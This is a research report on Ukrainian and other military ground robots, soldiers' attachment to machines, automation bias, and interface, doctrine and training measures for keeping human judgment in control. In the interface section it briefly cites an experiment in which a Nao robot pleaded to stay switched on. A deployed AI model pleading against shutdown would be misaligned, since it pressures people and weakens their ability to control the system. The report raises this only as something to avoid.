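Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 7,511 ground robot missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The October figure was 31,398, about a thousand a day (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*). Most of these missions deliver supplies or evacuate the wounded.

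Many robots don't survive long. A unit commander says robots near Kupiansk now last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15 (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*). He blames mines and small explosive drones.

Losses at this rate leave operators little time to bond with a robot. If every mission is equally dangerous, an average life of 15 missions means a 7% chance of loss on each mission, and an average of four means 25%. About one robot in 11 would complete 35 missions, the highest total reported for Scooby-Doo, if the chance of loss were 7%. At 25%, only about one in 24,000 would, so hardly any operator near Kupiansk can have a robot with a record like that.

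Losing machines quickly should weaken a bond that depends on months of driving or repairing the same one, but it should affect gratitude less.

Distance may also weaken attachment. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* describes a Reuters visit to NC13, a Ukrainian robot unit whose operators work from a command centre with screens and controllers. Unlike a bomb technician, they may never be near the robot when it is in danger. But other members of the unit handle the machines directly. A mechanic with the call sign Chimera prepares four-wheeled robots called Hyenas, which carry explosives to enemy positions and blow up with them. Attachment may therefore differ within a single unit, although knowing that a Hyena won't come back may limit the mechanic's attachment too.

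Cheap replacement makes losing a robot less costly, but its effect on attachment is less certain. Brady, one of the bomb technicians Carpenter interviewed, had spare robots and still didn't want to part with one whose quirks he had learned. National production figures are also a poor guide to how many robots a unit has available. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, judges that the failure of one robot assault won't matter much because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands, but Reuters reports that there are too few of them to send in swarms. The story of the assault also began with Russian sources (Defense Express, *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*).

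### What the press reports leave open

The clearest statement of indifference comes from the Reuters report on NC13. One speaker explains that robots don't need food, water or logs for shelters, and concludes, "we don't need to feel for them. It's a hunk of iron". The point is partly practical, since a commander who sends infantry has to keep them fed and sheltered. But the speaker is also saying that a robot doesn't call for sympathy, and Carpenter's interviews showed that an operator can believe this and still be sad to lose one.

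Some evidence could point the other way, but it is even weaker. Many Ukrainian robots have vivid names, such as Hyena, Bizon and Frodo, but these are model names, so they are not evidence of an operator's bond with a particular robot. The commander who compared ground robots to Persian elephants said the army really needed "Arabian steeds", which sounds more like a complaint about the robots' performance than a sign of affection.

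Mukhina's other article describes two local people on bicycles near the Russian border who stopped and hauled a stuck robot out of the mud with a rope. They presumably had no history with it, and wanting to help the army is enough to explain what they did. Nothing in the story suggests that the robot's operator would have taken a risk to get it back.

Reporters' interests may explain some of the contrast with Iraq. Journalists who wrote about Scooby-Doo were looking for a touching story, and the manufacturer willingly supplied one. Journalists in Ukraine mostly write about tactics, production and numbers, and the officers they interview want to show that robots save soldiers' lives. If a soldier had quietly buried a robot, it might never come up in such an interview. The wars also differ in distance, losses, supply and the kind of work robots do, so even if attachment really does differ,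 we couldn't tell from the comparison which of these caused it.

Researchers could start by putting Kolb's questions to Ukrainian operators who use the same model in different places, some near Kupiansk and others where robots last for months. If operators in the quieter places were sadder at the thought of losing their robot, the time they had spent with it would be a likely reason.

### Robots that carry the wounded

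When a robot is carrying a wounded soldier, protecting the robot also protects the soldier, so an operator who drives it with great care, or a medic who runs to it under fire, may have no feelings for the machine.

Suppose a robot carrying a wounded soldier breaks down in the open. The soldier has a 60% chance of dying if nobody reaches him and a 20% chance if a medic does. If the medic has a 10% chance of dying in the attempt, the attempt prevents 0.4 expected deaths and adds 0.1. If the robot were empty and the unit had a spare, recovering it at the same risk would add 0.1 expected deaths and prevent almost none. A list of recoveries therefore can't show attachment unless it records what each robot was carrying.

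Ukrainian units have been willing to lose several robots to save one person. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a soldier who spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Six robots were destroyed trying to reach him, and the seventh brought him back alive on a 64-kilometre mission. *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) describes another case, in which Russian drones and artillery were attacking the robots that evacuate wounded troops.

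These rescues are some of the best evidence from Ukraine that commanders treat robots as expendable when a life is at stake, though journalists are more likely to hear about the attempts that succeed. But the decision to risk a robot is easy when it could save a life, as it was in Kolb's survey. A commander reluctant to lose a robot would be more likely to hold it back from an ordinary delivery of water or batteries than from a rescue, and leave soldiers to carry the load on foot.

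## Which machine and interface designs reduce distorted judgment?

Of the design measures, showing operators the data behind a recommendation has the best military evidence, but in the main experiment it reduced distrust of software rather than excessive reliance on it. Asking people to judge a case before they see the machine's answer has had mixed results with civilians. Avoiding humanlike features may weaken attachment but can't prevent it, because soldiers named and mourned robots that looked like small tracked vehicles.

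### Should military robots look human?

Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023), in *Military robots should not look like a humans*, argue that humanlike robots would endanger lives because soldiers might confuse people with robots or become too attached to a robot to sacrifice it. They count a robot as humanlike if it could pass for a person at a distance, so two legs, two arms and human height are enough.

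Mamak and Kowalczewska argue that if robots are shaped like people, soldiers will shoot at some people by mistake, because a soldier who thinks an armed robot is approaching has good reason to shoot early and from far away. International law allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants, so the main legal concern is for people they may not attack, such as civilians and the wounded. Mamak and Kowalczewska add that a soldier who deliberately shot a civilian could claim to have mistaken them for a robot, since an honest mistake of fact can be a defence.

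They wrote in 2023 that no humanlike military robots had yet reached the battlefield. In 2026 the American start-up Foundation Future Industries gave Ukraine two Phantom MK-1 humanoids for trials in non-combat logistics and reconnaissance, according to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026). Ukraine's other ground robots carried out 66,000 missions in the first half of that year, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Ukraiński Terminator”. Pierwsze roboty humanoidalne przechodzą testy* (2026). A human figure near the front is therefore almost certainly a person, and few courts would believe a soldier who claimed to have mistaken one for a robot. That excuse would become more plausible if armies deployed humanoids by the thousand.

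Some buyers may want a robot to resemble a person. RFID世界网's *这家机器人公司拟向俄乌战场部署人形机器人士兵* (2026), an unsigned repost and so a weak source, describes the Phantom's heat signature as similar to a person's and suggests that it could mislead enemy infrared sights. A human shape is also practical because stairs, doors and most equipment are designed to fit human bodies.

Attachment is a weaker argument against the human shape in particular. Mamak and Kowalczewska rely partly on Nijssen's dilemma, in which some people hesitated to sacrifice a robot to save humans, and they concede that soldiers also become attached to robots that don't look human. Soldiers have named boxy robots such as PackBots, which shows that attachment doesn't require a human shape, but a human shape could still make it stronger or more common. To find out, researchers would have to give crews robots that differed only in shape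 and compare how readily the crews sacrificed them.

A rule against human shapes would also not cover robots that look like animals. The colonel who stopped the mine-clearing test seems to have pitied a many-legged machine because of how it moved. Mamak and Kowalczewska themselves cite the view that movement is crucial to such reactions.

Cappuccio and colleagues reply, in effect, that anthropomorphism is too basic a part of human perception to suppress, and that soldiers can benefit from it. They imagine drivers escorting a military convoy in which some vehicles drive themselves. A driver can often guess what a human colleague is about to do from how their vehicle moves, but would lack that information if the self-driving vehicles moved in a neutral, mechanical way. Signals that people understand at a glance also leave them more attention for other tasks. Cappuccio and colleagues call the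 evidence that anthropomorphism leads to risky behaviour "merely anecdotal" and reject a general ban on humanlike design. They expect monitoring and training to deal with any harmful attachment.

Cappuccio and colleagues' case for humanlike cues is also weakly supported. They acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether such cues would improve a convoy's performance, and rely partly on designers' common sense. They also mention Australian military software that presents information through virtual human characters, and infer that its designers saw no reason to worry. The designers may have been right, but their confidence isn't evidence of safety. Describing the contrary evidence as "merely anecdotal" also leaves out Wen and colleagues' simulation, in which people were more protective of a personified robot. Cappuccio and colleagues expect humanlike cues to help most in fast, dangerous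 situations, where they also expect automatic reactions to influence decisions most.

The convoy example supports designing machines to move in ways people can interpret, which doesn't require a human body. A truck without a face or a name can still slow down visibly before it stops. Designers could therefore follow Mamak and Kowalczewska's recommendation and keep much of the benefit that Cappuccio and colleagues describe.

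Johnson accepts that humanlike machines may be easier to work with, but worries that people will mistake a machine's speed and accuracy for tactical competence and feel less responsible for what it does. He still concludes that the evidence of harm is anecdotal and doesn't justify a prohibition. He draws heavily on Cappuccio and colleagues, so his conclusion isn't fully independent. Among other measures, he suggests systems that monitor "potential anthropomorphic risk", but he doesn't explain how they would detect it.

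Avoiding a human shape is sensible wherever another shape can do the job, mainly because it keeps people from being mistaken for robots. It would probably do much less to reduce operators' attachment.

### What an interface can change

Interface measures address the operator's decisions more directly. Most are meant to correct how much the operator relies on a machine's advice, whatever the reason.

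| Measure | Problem it addresses | Status | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record one's own judgment first | Deference to wrong advice | Tested on civilians | Time |
| Show source data | Accepting or rejecting advice blindly | Tested on soldiers | Reading time, and false reassurance if the data are wrong |
| Show how reliable the advice is | Trust that is too high or too low | General reliability tested on cadets; confidence in each recommendation proposed | Misleads if the figures are wrong |
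| Require a check before approval | Acting on wrong advice | Proposed | Delay |
| Use neutral wording and voice | Trust based on a machine's manner | Tested on civilians | Less natural communication |
| Make overrides quick and easy to find | Failure to stop a machine | Control over forecasts tested on civilians; quick military controls proposed | Hasty or accidental overrides |
| Show spare stock and replacement time | Needless risks to save a robot | Proposed | Misleads if stock records are out of date |

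### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People who see a recommendation first may anchor on it, meaning they adjust too little from it. Making them commit to their own answer beforehand should force them to think about the evidence. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two online experiments with members of the public.

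In the first, 150 people in Spain each judged three criminal cases. They read witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence, and a fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. The AI was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half the participants gave their own judgment and then confirmed or changed the AI's assessment. The others did these two steps in the opposite order.

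The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants, mostly from Mexico and Spain, and nine cases. The AI was wrong in three of them, although the researchers had made the statements less ambiguous.

| People who were right when the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI's assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: own judgment, AI's assessment not on screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| First experiment: after confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |
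| Second experiment: after confirming or changing the AI's assessment, right in all three cases | 31.3% | 29.5% |

The large difference in the top row is between people who had not yet seen the AI's mistake and people who had. It shows that wrong advice makes people's judgments worse, but not that judging first protects them from it. The second experiment found the same effect on a 0-to-100 guilt scale. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged first gave an average rating of 18.1, while those who had already seen the AI's wrong assessment gave 28.2. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8.

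Once both groups had responded to the AI's assessment, chance could explain the remaining differences between them. Judging first also did not significantly reduce the number of people who adopted the AI's wrong answer. In the second experiment, 21.1% of those who judged first did so at least once, compared with 24.2% of the others. The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. Judging first could plausibly have changed final accuracy by anything from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 13.

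In the first experiment, 49 of the 74 people who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right, but only 32 were still right after seeing its mistake. Ten ended up with the AI's answer, and the other 32 chose "medium". The mistake seems to have made many people unsure without fully persuading them. An officer who must approve or reject a strike has no "medium" option, so it is hard to predict how the same doubt would affect that decision.

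Earlier experiments were more encouraging. Agudo and colleagues cite one in which people had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who answered before seeing the AI's wrong suggestion did better and followed it less. In another, on predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, people were most accurate when they judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's assessment.

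The main drawback for a military unit is the delay. Thirty seconds per target adds 25 minutes to a list of 50. A headquarters can usually spare that time, but a Patriot crew with a minute to decide can't spare 30 seconds. Even if accuracy didn't improve, a record of first and final answers would show how often operators abandoned a correct judgment in favor of the software's, and whether they did so more often with a system they had used for years.

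### Showing sources and reliability

An operator who has the source data on the screen can reject a recommendation because of a specific fault, such as an old photograph. The Israeli replica study is the best test because its participants were military personnel. According to Shereshevsky, their preference for human analysts over software disappeared when they had more detailed information. The scenarios in the second experiment came with three pieces of source data, according to a reader's comment below Schneier's post about the study.

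The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* says the features reduce algorithm aversion and encourage more thoughtful evaluation. But a smaller gap between software and analysts doesn't show that people made better decisions. They may have approved more of the software's sound recommendations, more of its bad ones, or both. To find out, researchers would need to include faulty recommendations and count how many people rejected them with and without the data.

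In a controlled study for the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) found some evidence that experienced professionals made more accurate decisions when they worked with AI that gave more explainable recommendations. Yet self-described experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms, so an explanation can improve accuracy without making people like the system. Hood also found that self-described non-experts were more likely to accept recommendations when the AI presented them differently each time. Designers who vary a display to keep operators alert should therefore check that they aren't just making the advice more persuasive.

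Reliability figures could help operators decide when to check a recommendation closely. The West Point cadets switched answers more often when the adviser had been tested extensively, which suggests that soldiers use such information when they have it. But operators can't tell from a general accuracy figure which recommendations are wrong.

Confidence figures for individual recommendations might reduce distorted judgment. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, marking 80 as 97.5% likely to be right and 20 as 60% likely. If these figures are accurate, about two of the 80 and eight of the 20 will be wrong. An operator who checks only the 20 does a fifth of the work of checking them all and could catch most of the errors.

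Displaying confidence figures works only if they are accurate in the field. Software could assign high confidence to a match between a building and its entry in a target database even though the entry is years out of date. The display should therefore also show when someone last verified the intelligence. Even a clear warning about old intelligence can fail if commanders bypass it, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike.

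### Required checks

A required check would make such a warning harder to bypass. Before approving a target, for instance, an officer might have to open a recent image and record its date and what it shows. An "I have checked" box would be much weaker, because a hurried officer can tick it without looking.

If a proper check took three minutes, 1,000 targets would need 50 hours of work, or five hours each for a team of ten. If commanders don't provide the staff or time, operators are likely to take shortcuts. Commanders could reserve the longest checks for targets based on old intelligence or strikes that might kill many civilians, though they would then depend on the system to identify those cases correctly.

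It also matters which choice requires extra work. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, software that Catalan prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Officials reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, and a second person must validate any change to its estimate. This may prevent careless changes, but it also makes disagreement more work than agreement. An officer who doubts a target shouldn't need more signatures to reject it than to approve it.

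Agudo and colleagues suggest a different arrangement, in which a person decides, the AI gives a second opinion and someone else reviews any disagreement. Suppose the person and the AI each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 32 cases, which the reviewer has to examine. In four other cases they will agree on the wrong answer, so nobody will catch the error. If both rely on the same faulty database, they will make more of the same mistakes and more errors will get through.

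### Wording, voice and overrides

Neutral wording is meant to stop operators from treating a machine's manner as a sign of competence. A targeting system might display "Possible launcher, 60% confidence, image from 14:02" instead of "I think I've found a launcher!" Warm phrasing led people to accept more wrong answers from a chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, but Holbrook and colleagues found only slightly less deference to a text-only machine than to a talking one. Changing the wording is easy, but these results are not evidence that it would greatly reduce deference.

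Neutral warnings can be spoken as well as written. An operator who is steering a robot may need a plain spoken alert because they can't look away from the camera feed. A military machine should never plead to stay on, as the Nao robot did in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment.

A good override must be quick to use, and operators must be able to see that they need it. Even in Agudo and colleagues' simple interface, people could confirm the AI's assessment with one click but needed a second step to change it. Extra steps like this may not affect someone with time to think, but they are a greater obstacle for a crew with seconds to act. A stop button alone might not have helped the Patriot crew whose battery shot down the F/A-18, because they also needed a clear warning that the system would fire unless someone stopped it.

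An easy override might also lead soldiers to rely on a system more, which is useful if the system is good. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) cites a study in which people were less averse to an algorithm when they had some control over its forecast.

However, people who can stop a machine might also stop it when it is right. A frightened crew might reject a correct warning, and a pilot who is fond of a drone might pull it out of danger before it finishes its task. For weapons, designers could make holding fire easier than firing, but even this is risky for a crew under missile attack.

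### Showing what a lost robot would cost

These measures would do little for an operator who wants to run out and rescue a robot, because that operator isn't responding to a machine's advice. A control screen that shows how easily a stuck robot can be replaced could help. It might show that there is a spare in the truck, or that a new one will take six days to arrive.

In the earlier example of a retrieval under fire, cutting the wait from 60 days to six lowered the highest acceptable risk of death from 10% to 1%. A soldier who wrongly believed the wait was 60 days could make a bad decision without being attached to the robot, and the display would correct that belief. The display might not sway an operator like Brady, who knew his team had spares but didn't want to get used to another robot. If operators still took large risks when the screen showed an available spare, their commander would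 have better reason to suspect attachment or strong reluctance to switch robots.

Seeing a long replacement time could also lead operators to overvalue the robot. If the screen shows "60 days" but nothing about the danger outside, the operator sees only reasons to retrieve it. The screen should also show known threats along the route and whether waiting would make the retrieval safer. Someone would have to keep the stock records up to date, because a team might abandon a robot it needs if the database lists a spare that doesn't exist.

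### When a safeguard makes people too sceptical

A measure against over-reliance increases algorithm aversion when it makes people reject more advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" may have this effect because it applies equally to every recommendation. Requiring extra work only for approvals may also have this effect.

Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. The table compares three operators. The first accepts every recommendation. The second responds to a general warning by rejecting a fifth of them at random. The third uses source data to reject six of the ten wrong ones, but also rejects nine of the 90 right ones.

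| | Accepts everything | General warning | Source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 18 | 9 |
| Total errors | 10 | 26 | 13 |
| Total harm if accepting a wrong recommendation is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one | 100 | 98 | 49 |

Even the source data increase the total number of errors, because so much of the advice was right. They are worthwhile only because, in this example, acting on wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice. Even with that difference in harm, the general warning barely helps. If *a* is the share of recommendations that are right, rejecting some of them at random reduces harm only if accepting a wrong one is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as bad as rejecting a right one. For software that is right 90% of the time, that threshold is nine.

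A commander therefore needs to know which error the unit is making before choosing a remedy. A general warning could make personnel who already distrust software, as the Israeli participants did, even less willing to use good advice. The right amount of caution also depends on the decision. When a strike might hit a school, accepting a wrong recommendation could easily be more than nine times as bad as missing a real target. For a crew facing an incoming missile, rejecting a correct warning could be as deadly as accepting a false one.

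## Do doctrine and training reduce distorted judgment?

Training can make people check a machine's advice more carefully, but the clearest tests used civilian tasks or simulations and concerned automation bias, not attachment. The main American directive on autonomous weapons mentions neither problem, and it doesn't apply to unarmed robots like the ones soldiers named and mourned in Iraq. Commanders could reduce some risks by keeping spare robots or practising overrides, but the effect of these measures on attachment is unknown.

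### What the directives require

The main American text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, people who command or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever those weapons use force. The armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training, which must cover the system's limitations as well as its capabilities. A weapon's controls must make clear which actions the operator performs, which the system performs, and how to switch the system's functions off.

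These rules could prevent some failures to override a weapon. For instance, the crew whose Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 might have seen the danger if they had fully understood the battery's automatic mode. But the directive exempts some weapons from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need before development and again before use. One exemption covers human-supervised weapons that defend a base against sudden attack. Their crews may have very little time to intervene, although the rules on training and controls still apply.

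The word "appropriate" is also vague. An officer who looks at a target for 20 seconds before approving it has exercised some judgment, but the directive doesn't specify how much is enough. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it gives bomb-disposal teams no guidance on when to send a PackBot, hold it back or go out to retrieve it. Any such guidance would have to come from bomb-disposal procedures.

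The directive may not cover all targeting software. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out and ranking targets, but a program that compiles a target list weeks before a strike might not count as part of a weapon. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

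British and NATO policies use similarly general language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These phrases could apply to an operator who is too fond of a robot to send it towards a bomb, but they wouldn't prompt a commander to look for that problem. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, addresses automation bias more directly, with a provision on training personnel against it. Such training might reduce undue deference to machines, but it wouldn't stop a soldier from running out to save a robot.

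On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. In July, Just Security described the update as pending. The deadline passed in early September, and if the Pentagon has issued a new version, it has attracted little press coverage.

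The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders a curriculum to teach national security personnel about AI's capabilities and limitations. The memorandum doesn't mention attachment or automation bias, though a course on limitations could easily include both.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill is more detailed. It would require that people be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the weapons record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the entries included how long each operator had worked with the machine, researchers could look for signs that operators are slower to stop familiar machines than new ones.

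Stricter rules may have little effect if nobody enforces them. A congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The Senate draft would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

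### Should soldiers call machines teammates?

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO write that most defence organisations have adopted the idea of human-machine teaming. They support it and argue that some machines have to act without constant steering, because the enemy may jam the radio link, events may move too fast, or there may be too many robots for people to control individually. Someone must then decide which tasks belong to people and which to machines.

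Van Diggelen and colleagues would leave every moral decision to people, meaning any decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy. A machine could still find its own route, or carry out a moral decision that a person had already made. For example, a guided torpedo that hits the ship an officer chose isn't making a moral decision. The researchers find it harder to classify a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound.

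They also insist that people need enough time and information to make their decisions. Otherwise, the person nominally in charge becomes a scapegoat for a badly designed system. Thinking of people and machines as a team draws attention to who does what and when. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that people learn to predict a machine's responses as they gain experience with it, which could improve their control.

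The argument against calling a machine a "teammate" is that the word may encourage loyalties that make sense only between people. The US Army's Soldier's Creed includes a promise never to leave a fallen comrade, and a soldier who thought of a robot as a comrade might feel bound to go back for it. Kolb worried that soldiers might not use a machine as intended if they valued it as a team member, and Johnson worried that they might protect an AI teammate at the expense of their human adversary. Talk of a shared decision may also blur who is responsible, because a machine can't answer for a mistake as a human teammate can.

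Both sides could be right, because van Diggelen and colleagues are defending a way of dividing up work that doesn't require anyone to call a robot a teammate. The objections depend on how the word affects soldiers, and the evidence for a strong effect is weak. In the reconnaissance simulation with a synthetic pilot, people who spoke of the pilot as a person didn't trust it more. In Kolb's survey, 30% of robot users thought a robot should be treated as a member of the team, but only 11% would be very or extremely sad to lose theirs, so at least some soldiers use the term without much feeling.

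Researchers could test the effect of the word "teammate" by giving two groups the same robot with manuals that differ only in whether they call it a teammate or equipment. They could then compare how readily each group sacrificed the robot. In the meantime, armies could talk about teaming when they plan who does what, and use plain words such as "equipment" for the machine in orders about recovering it. This would take almost no effort, even if it made no difference.

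### Warnings, failures and accountability

Researchers have been testing ways to reduce automation bias for more than 25 years. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) studied accountability, and Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied the effect of letting people experience a system's failures. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) summarises this older research and adds an experiment in which participants used an AI-based dashboard to select job applicants.

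| Measure | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Making people accountable for their performance or accuracy | Flight simulation | Less automation bias |
| Having a crew decide instead of one person | Flight simulation | No less automation bias |
| Explaining automation bias and encouraging people to verify | Flight simulation | Better performance |
| Letting people experience the system's errors in training | Process control | Less reliance on the system afterwards |
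| Warning people that the system can make errors | Selecting job applicants | More checking |
| Telling people that they are responsible for the decision | Selecting job applicants | No increase in checking |

The crew result matters for military units because a second operator is an obvious safeguard, and two people who both assume the software is right may be no better than one. In the same study, participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify did better than those who were only prompted to verify, so learning about the bias seems to have helped.

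In an experiment, Kupfer and colleagues gave participants either general information about the system, a warning about its errors, or a reminder of their responsibility. Those who received the warning checked more and had a higher opinion of their own decisions, though this doesn't show that their decisions were better. Participants who checked more did choose more suitable applicants, but the researchers didn't assign how much each person checked, so the more careful participants may have been better at the task anyway.

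The reminder of responsibility surprisingly didn't work, although accountability had reduced automation bias in the flight simulation. This may be because people behave differently when they expect to have to justify a decision to someone. If so, putting a sentence about personal responsibility in a directive won't help much. A commander might achieve more by picking a few approvals and rejections each week and asking the officers to explain them. Asking about both matters because officers who have to justify only their rejections have a reason to follow the system.

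Letting operators experience failures takes some planning when the system is reliable. If software is wrong 2% of the time, a trainee who works through 50 recommendations has a 36% chance of seeing no errors (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The trainee would need about 150 recommendations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Instructors therefore have to plant errors in the exercises. They should also tell trainees how often the system fails in the field, or trainees may greatly overestimate its error rate and start rejecting good advice.

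This kind of training would probably do less to reduce attachment. Seeing a robot fail may lower an operator's trust in it without making the operator any less fond of it. Brady, the bomb technician, didn't want to switch robots, partly because he knew his own robot's quirks well. Failure training might still stop an attached operator from deferring to bad advice by giving them a habit of checking it, but it wouldn't give them a reason to leave the robot behind under fire.

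### Why the West Point result doesn't prove that training works

The most encouraging recent result is from a 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues, in which West Point cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as young civilians. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, overstates this result. The study compared two existing groups and didn't compare trained cadets with untrained ones, or test the same cadets before and after a course, so it doesn't show that training caused the difference.

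The cadets had probably learned something about AI. West Point's academic theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine", and Defense One reports that cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI. However, the academy may also have selected people who were already careful. The cadets and civilians differed in sex ratio and nationality, although the article calls the civilians demographically similar. Experience with AI didn't predict these errors in the adjusted analysis.

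Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, made a weaker claim than the headline did. He told Defense One that the study suggests training "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is probably not typical of today's military.

A military academy could fairly easily run a proper test. Researchers could randomly assign half the cadets to take an AI course in the autumn and the other half to take it in the spring, then test everyone before the spring course begins. If the course reduced the share of cadets who accept a piece of wrong advice from 18% to 8%, about the gap between the civilians and the cadets, they would need about 175 cadets in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with one decision per person. If training explained only half of the gap, they would need about 820 in each group, or fewer people making several decisions each.

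### Training soldiers to trust robots

Some training aims instead to increase soldiers' trust in machines. Government Executive's *Soldiers Don't Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* describes a survey of 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy. A significant majority were unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous lethal weapons. The benefits that most persuaded respondents were safety, accuracy, reliability and less harm to civilians and their own side, while saving money persuaded them less.

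The article presents the survey as evidence that frontline personnel are more apprehensive than their commanders, but the respondents were Australian cadets still in training. Among the Americans Lushenko surveyed, cadets were more trusting than senior officers. The Australian cadets were also considering weapons that choose their own targets, so we can't infer from their answers whether they would object to a robot that carries rucksacks. If the weapons aren't reliable enough, the cadets' reluctance is good judgment, and training shouldn't try to remove it.

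The same article describes a proposal by Daniel Yurkovich, a US Marine Corps major, to have Marines train their own robots. Each Marine would teach the robot's software in a video game, starting from a basic level of knowledge. The software would be stored on a removable device that the Marine would plug into the real robot before an exercise or operation. Yurkovich hoped this would produce calibrated trust, but his experiment was inconclusive.

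His paper's title, "This Is My Robot. There Are Many Like It But This One Is Mine", adapts a line that Marines learn about their rifles and comes close to describing attachment to a particular machine. People seem to grow more attached to technology they have built or altered, according to earlier work cited by You and Robert, and a Marine would spend many hours shaping this robot. The training could therefore increase attachment even if it also taught the Marine exactly what the robot can and can't do.

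The removable device might limit the damage. If the unit kept a copy of the software, a Marine could lose the robot without losing months of training, and would have less reason to rescue it. Without a copy, a Marine might think the device worth running through gunfire to recover. Any unit that tried Yurkovich's idea should back up the software regularly and let Marines practise loading it into a different robot.

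### What units can do

Commanders can also pool robots so that no operator keeps the same one for long. British Reaper squadrons already share aircraft, though they do it to reduce fatigue.

For bomb-disposal teams, pooling robots could easily do more harm than good. Suppose that operators who keep changing robots fail on an extra 2% of missions, and that each failure sends someone to the bomb on foot at a 0.5% risk of death. Over 1,000 missions, this adds 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.1 expected deaths. In the earlier retrieval example, an attached soldier who made a run at 15% risk added 0.05 expected deaths, so pooling would have to prevent more than two such runs per 1,000 missions to be worthwhile. Nobody knows how common these runs are, but the best-known case is a single second-hand story. Pooling therefore seems unwise unless the robots are so alike that switching causes almost no extra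 failures.

Spare robots are a better option because they help whether or not operators are attached to their machines. A team with a spare has less reason to risk a life for a damaged robot and can keep working if it loses one. The spare should be one the operator has driven recently, or someone like Brady may still hesitate to give up the familiar machine. The main drawback is cost.

Units could also write down in advance when to abandon a machine. Recovering a robot prevents *n* × *d* × *w* expected deaths, where *n* is the number of bombs the team would have to approach on foot before a new robot arrives, *d* is the risk of death each time, and *w* is the chance that the recovered robot will work. Running out to recover it is worthwhile only if the risk of dying in the attempt is lower than that. If the team has a working spare in the truck, *n* is zero, so the robot's usefulness alone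 doesn't justify running through gunfire.

A soldier under fire can't do this calculation, so the commander would have to turn it into a short instruction, such as "If we have a spare, leave the robot until the shooting stops." The instruction would need exceptions for a robot carrying a wounded soldier or one the enemy could capture and use. It would also help soldiers who aren't attached to the robot but overestimate how hard it is to replace. The team leader should probably decide instead of the operator, although a leader can grow fond of a robot too.

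Override drills would give operators practice at rejecting advice and stopping machines. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarises several proposals by US Air Force officers. Michael Brode wants operators to train both with and without automation, so they learn when to override it and how to manage if it fails. Justin Gates recommends more manual flying practice, citing the Air France 447 crash, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots were poorly prepared to take over. William Edwards proposes that drone crews learn to treat AI as a partner whose reasoning they keep checking, and train alongside military lawyers.

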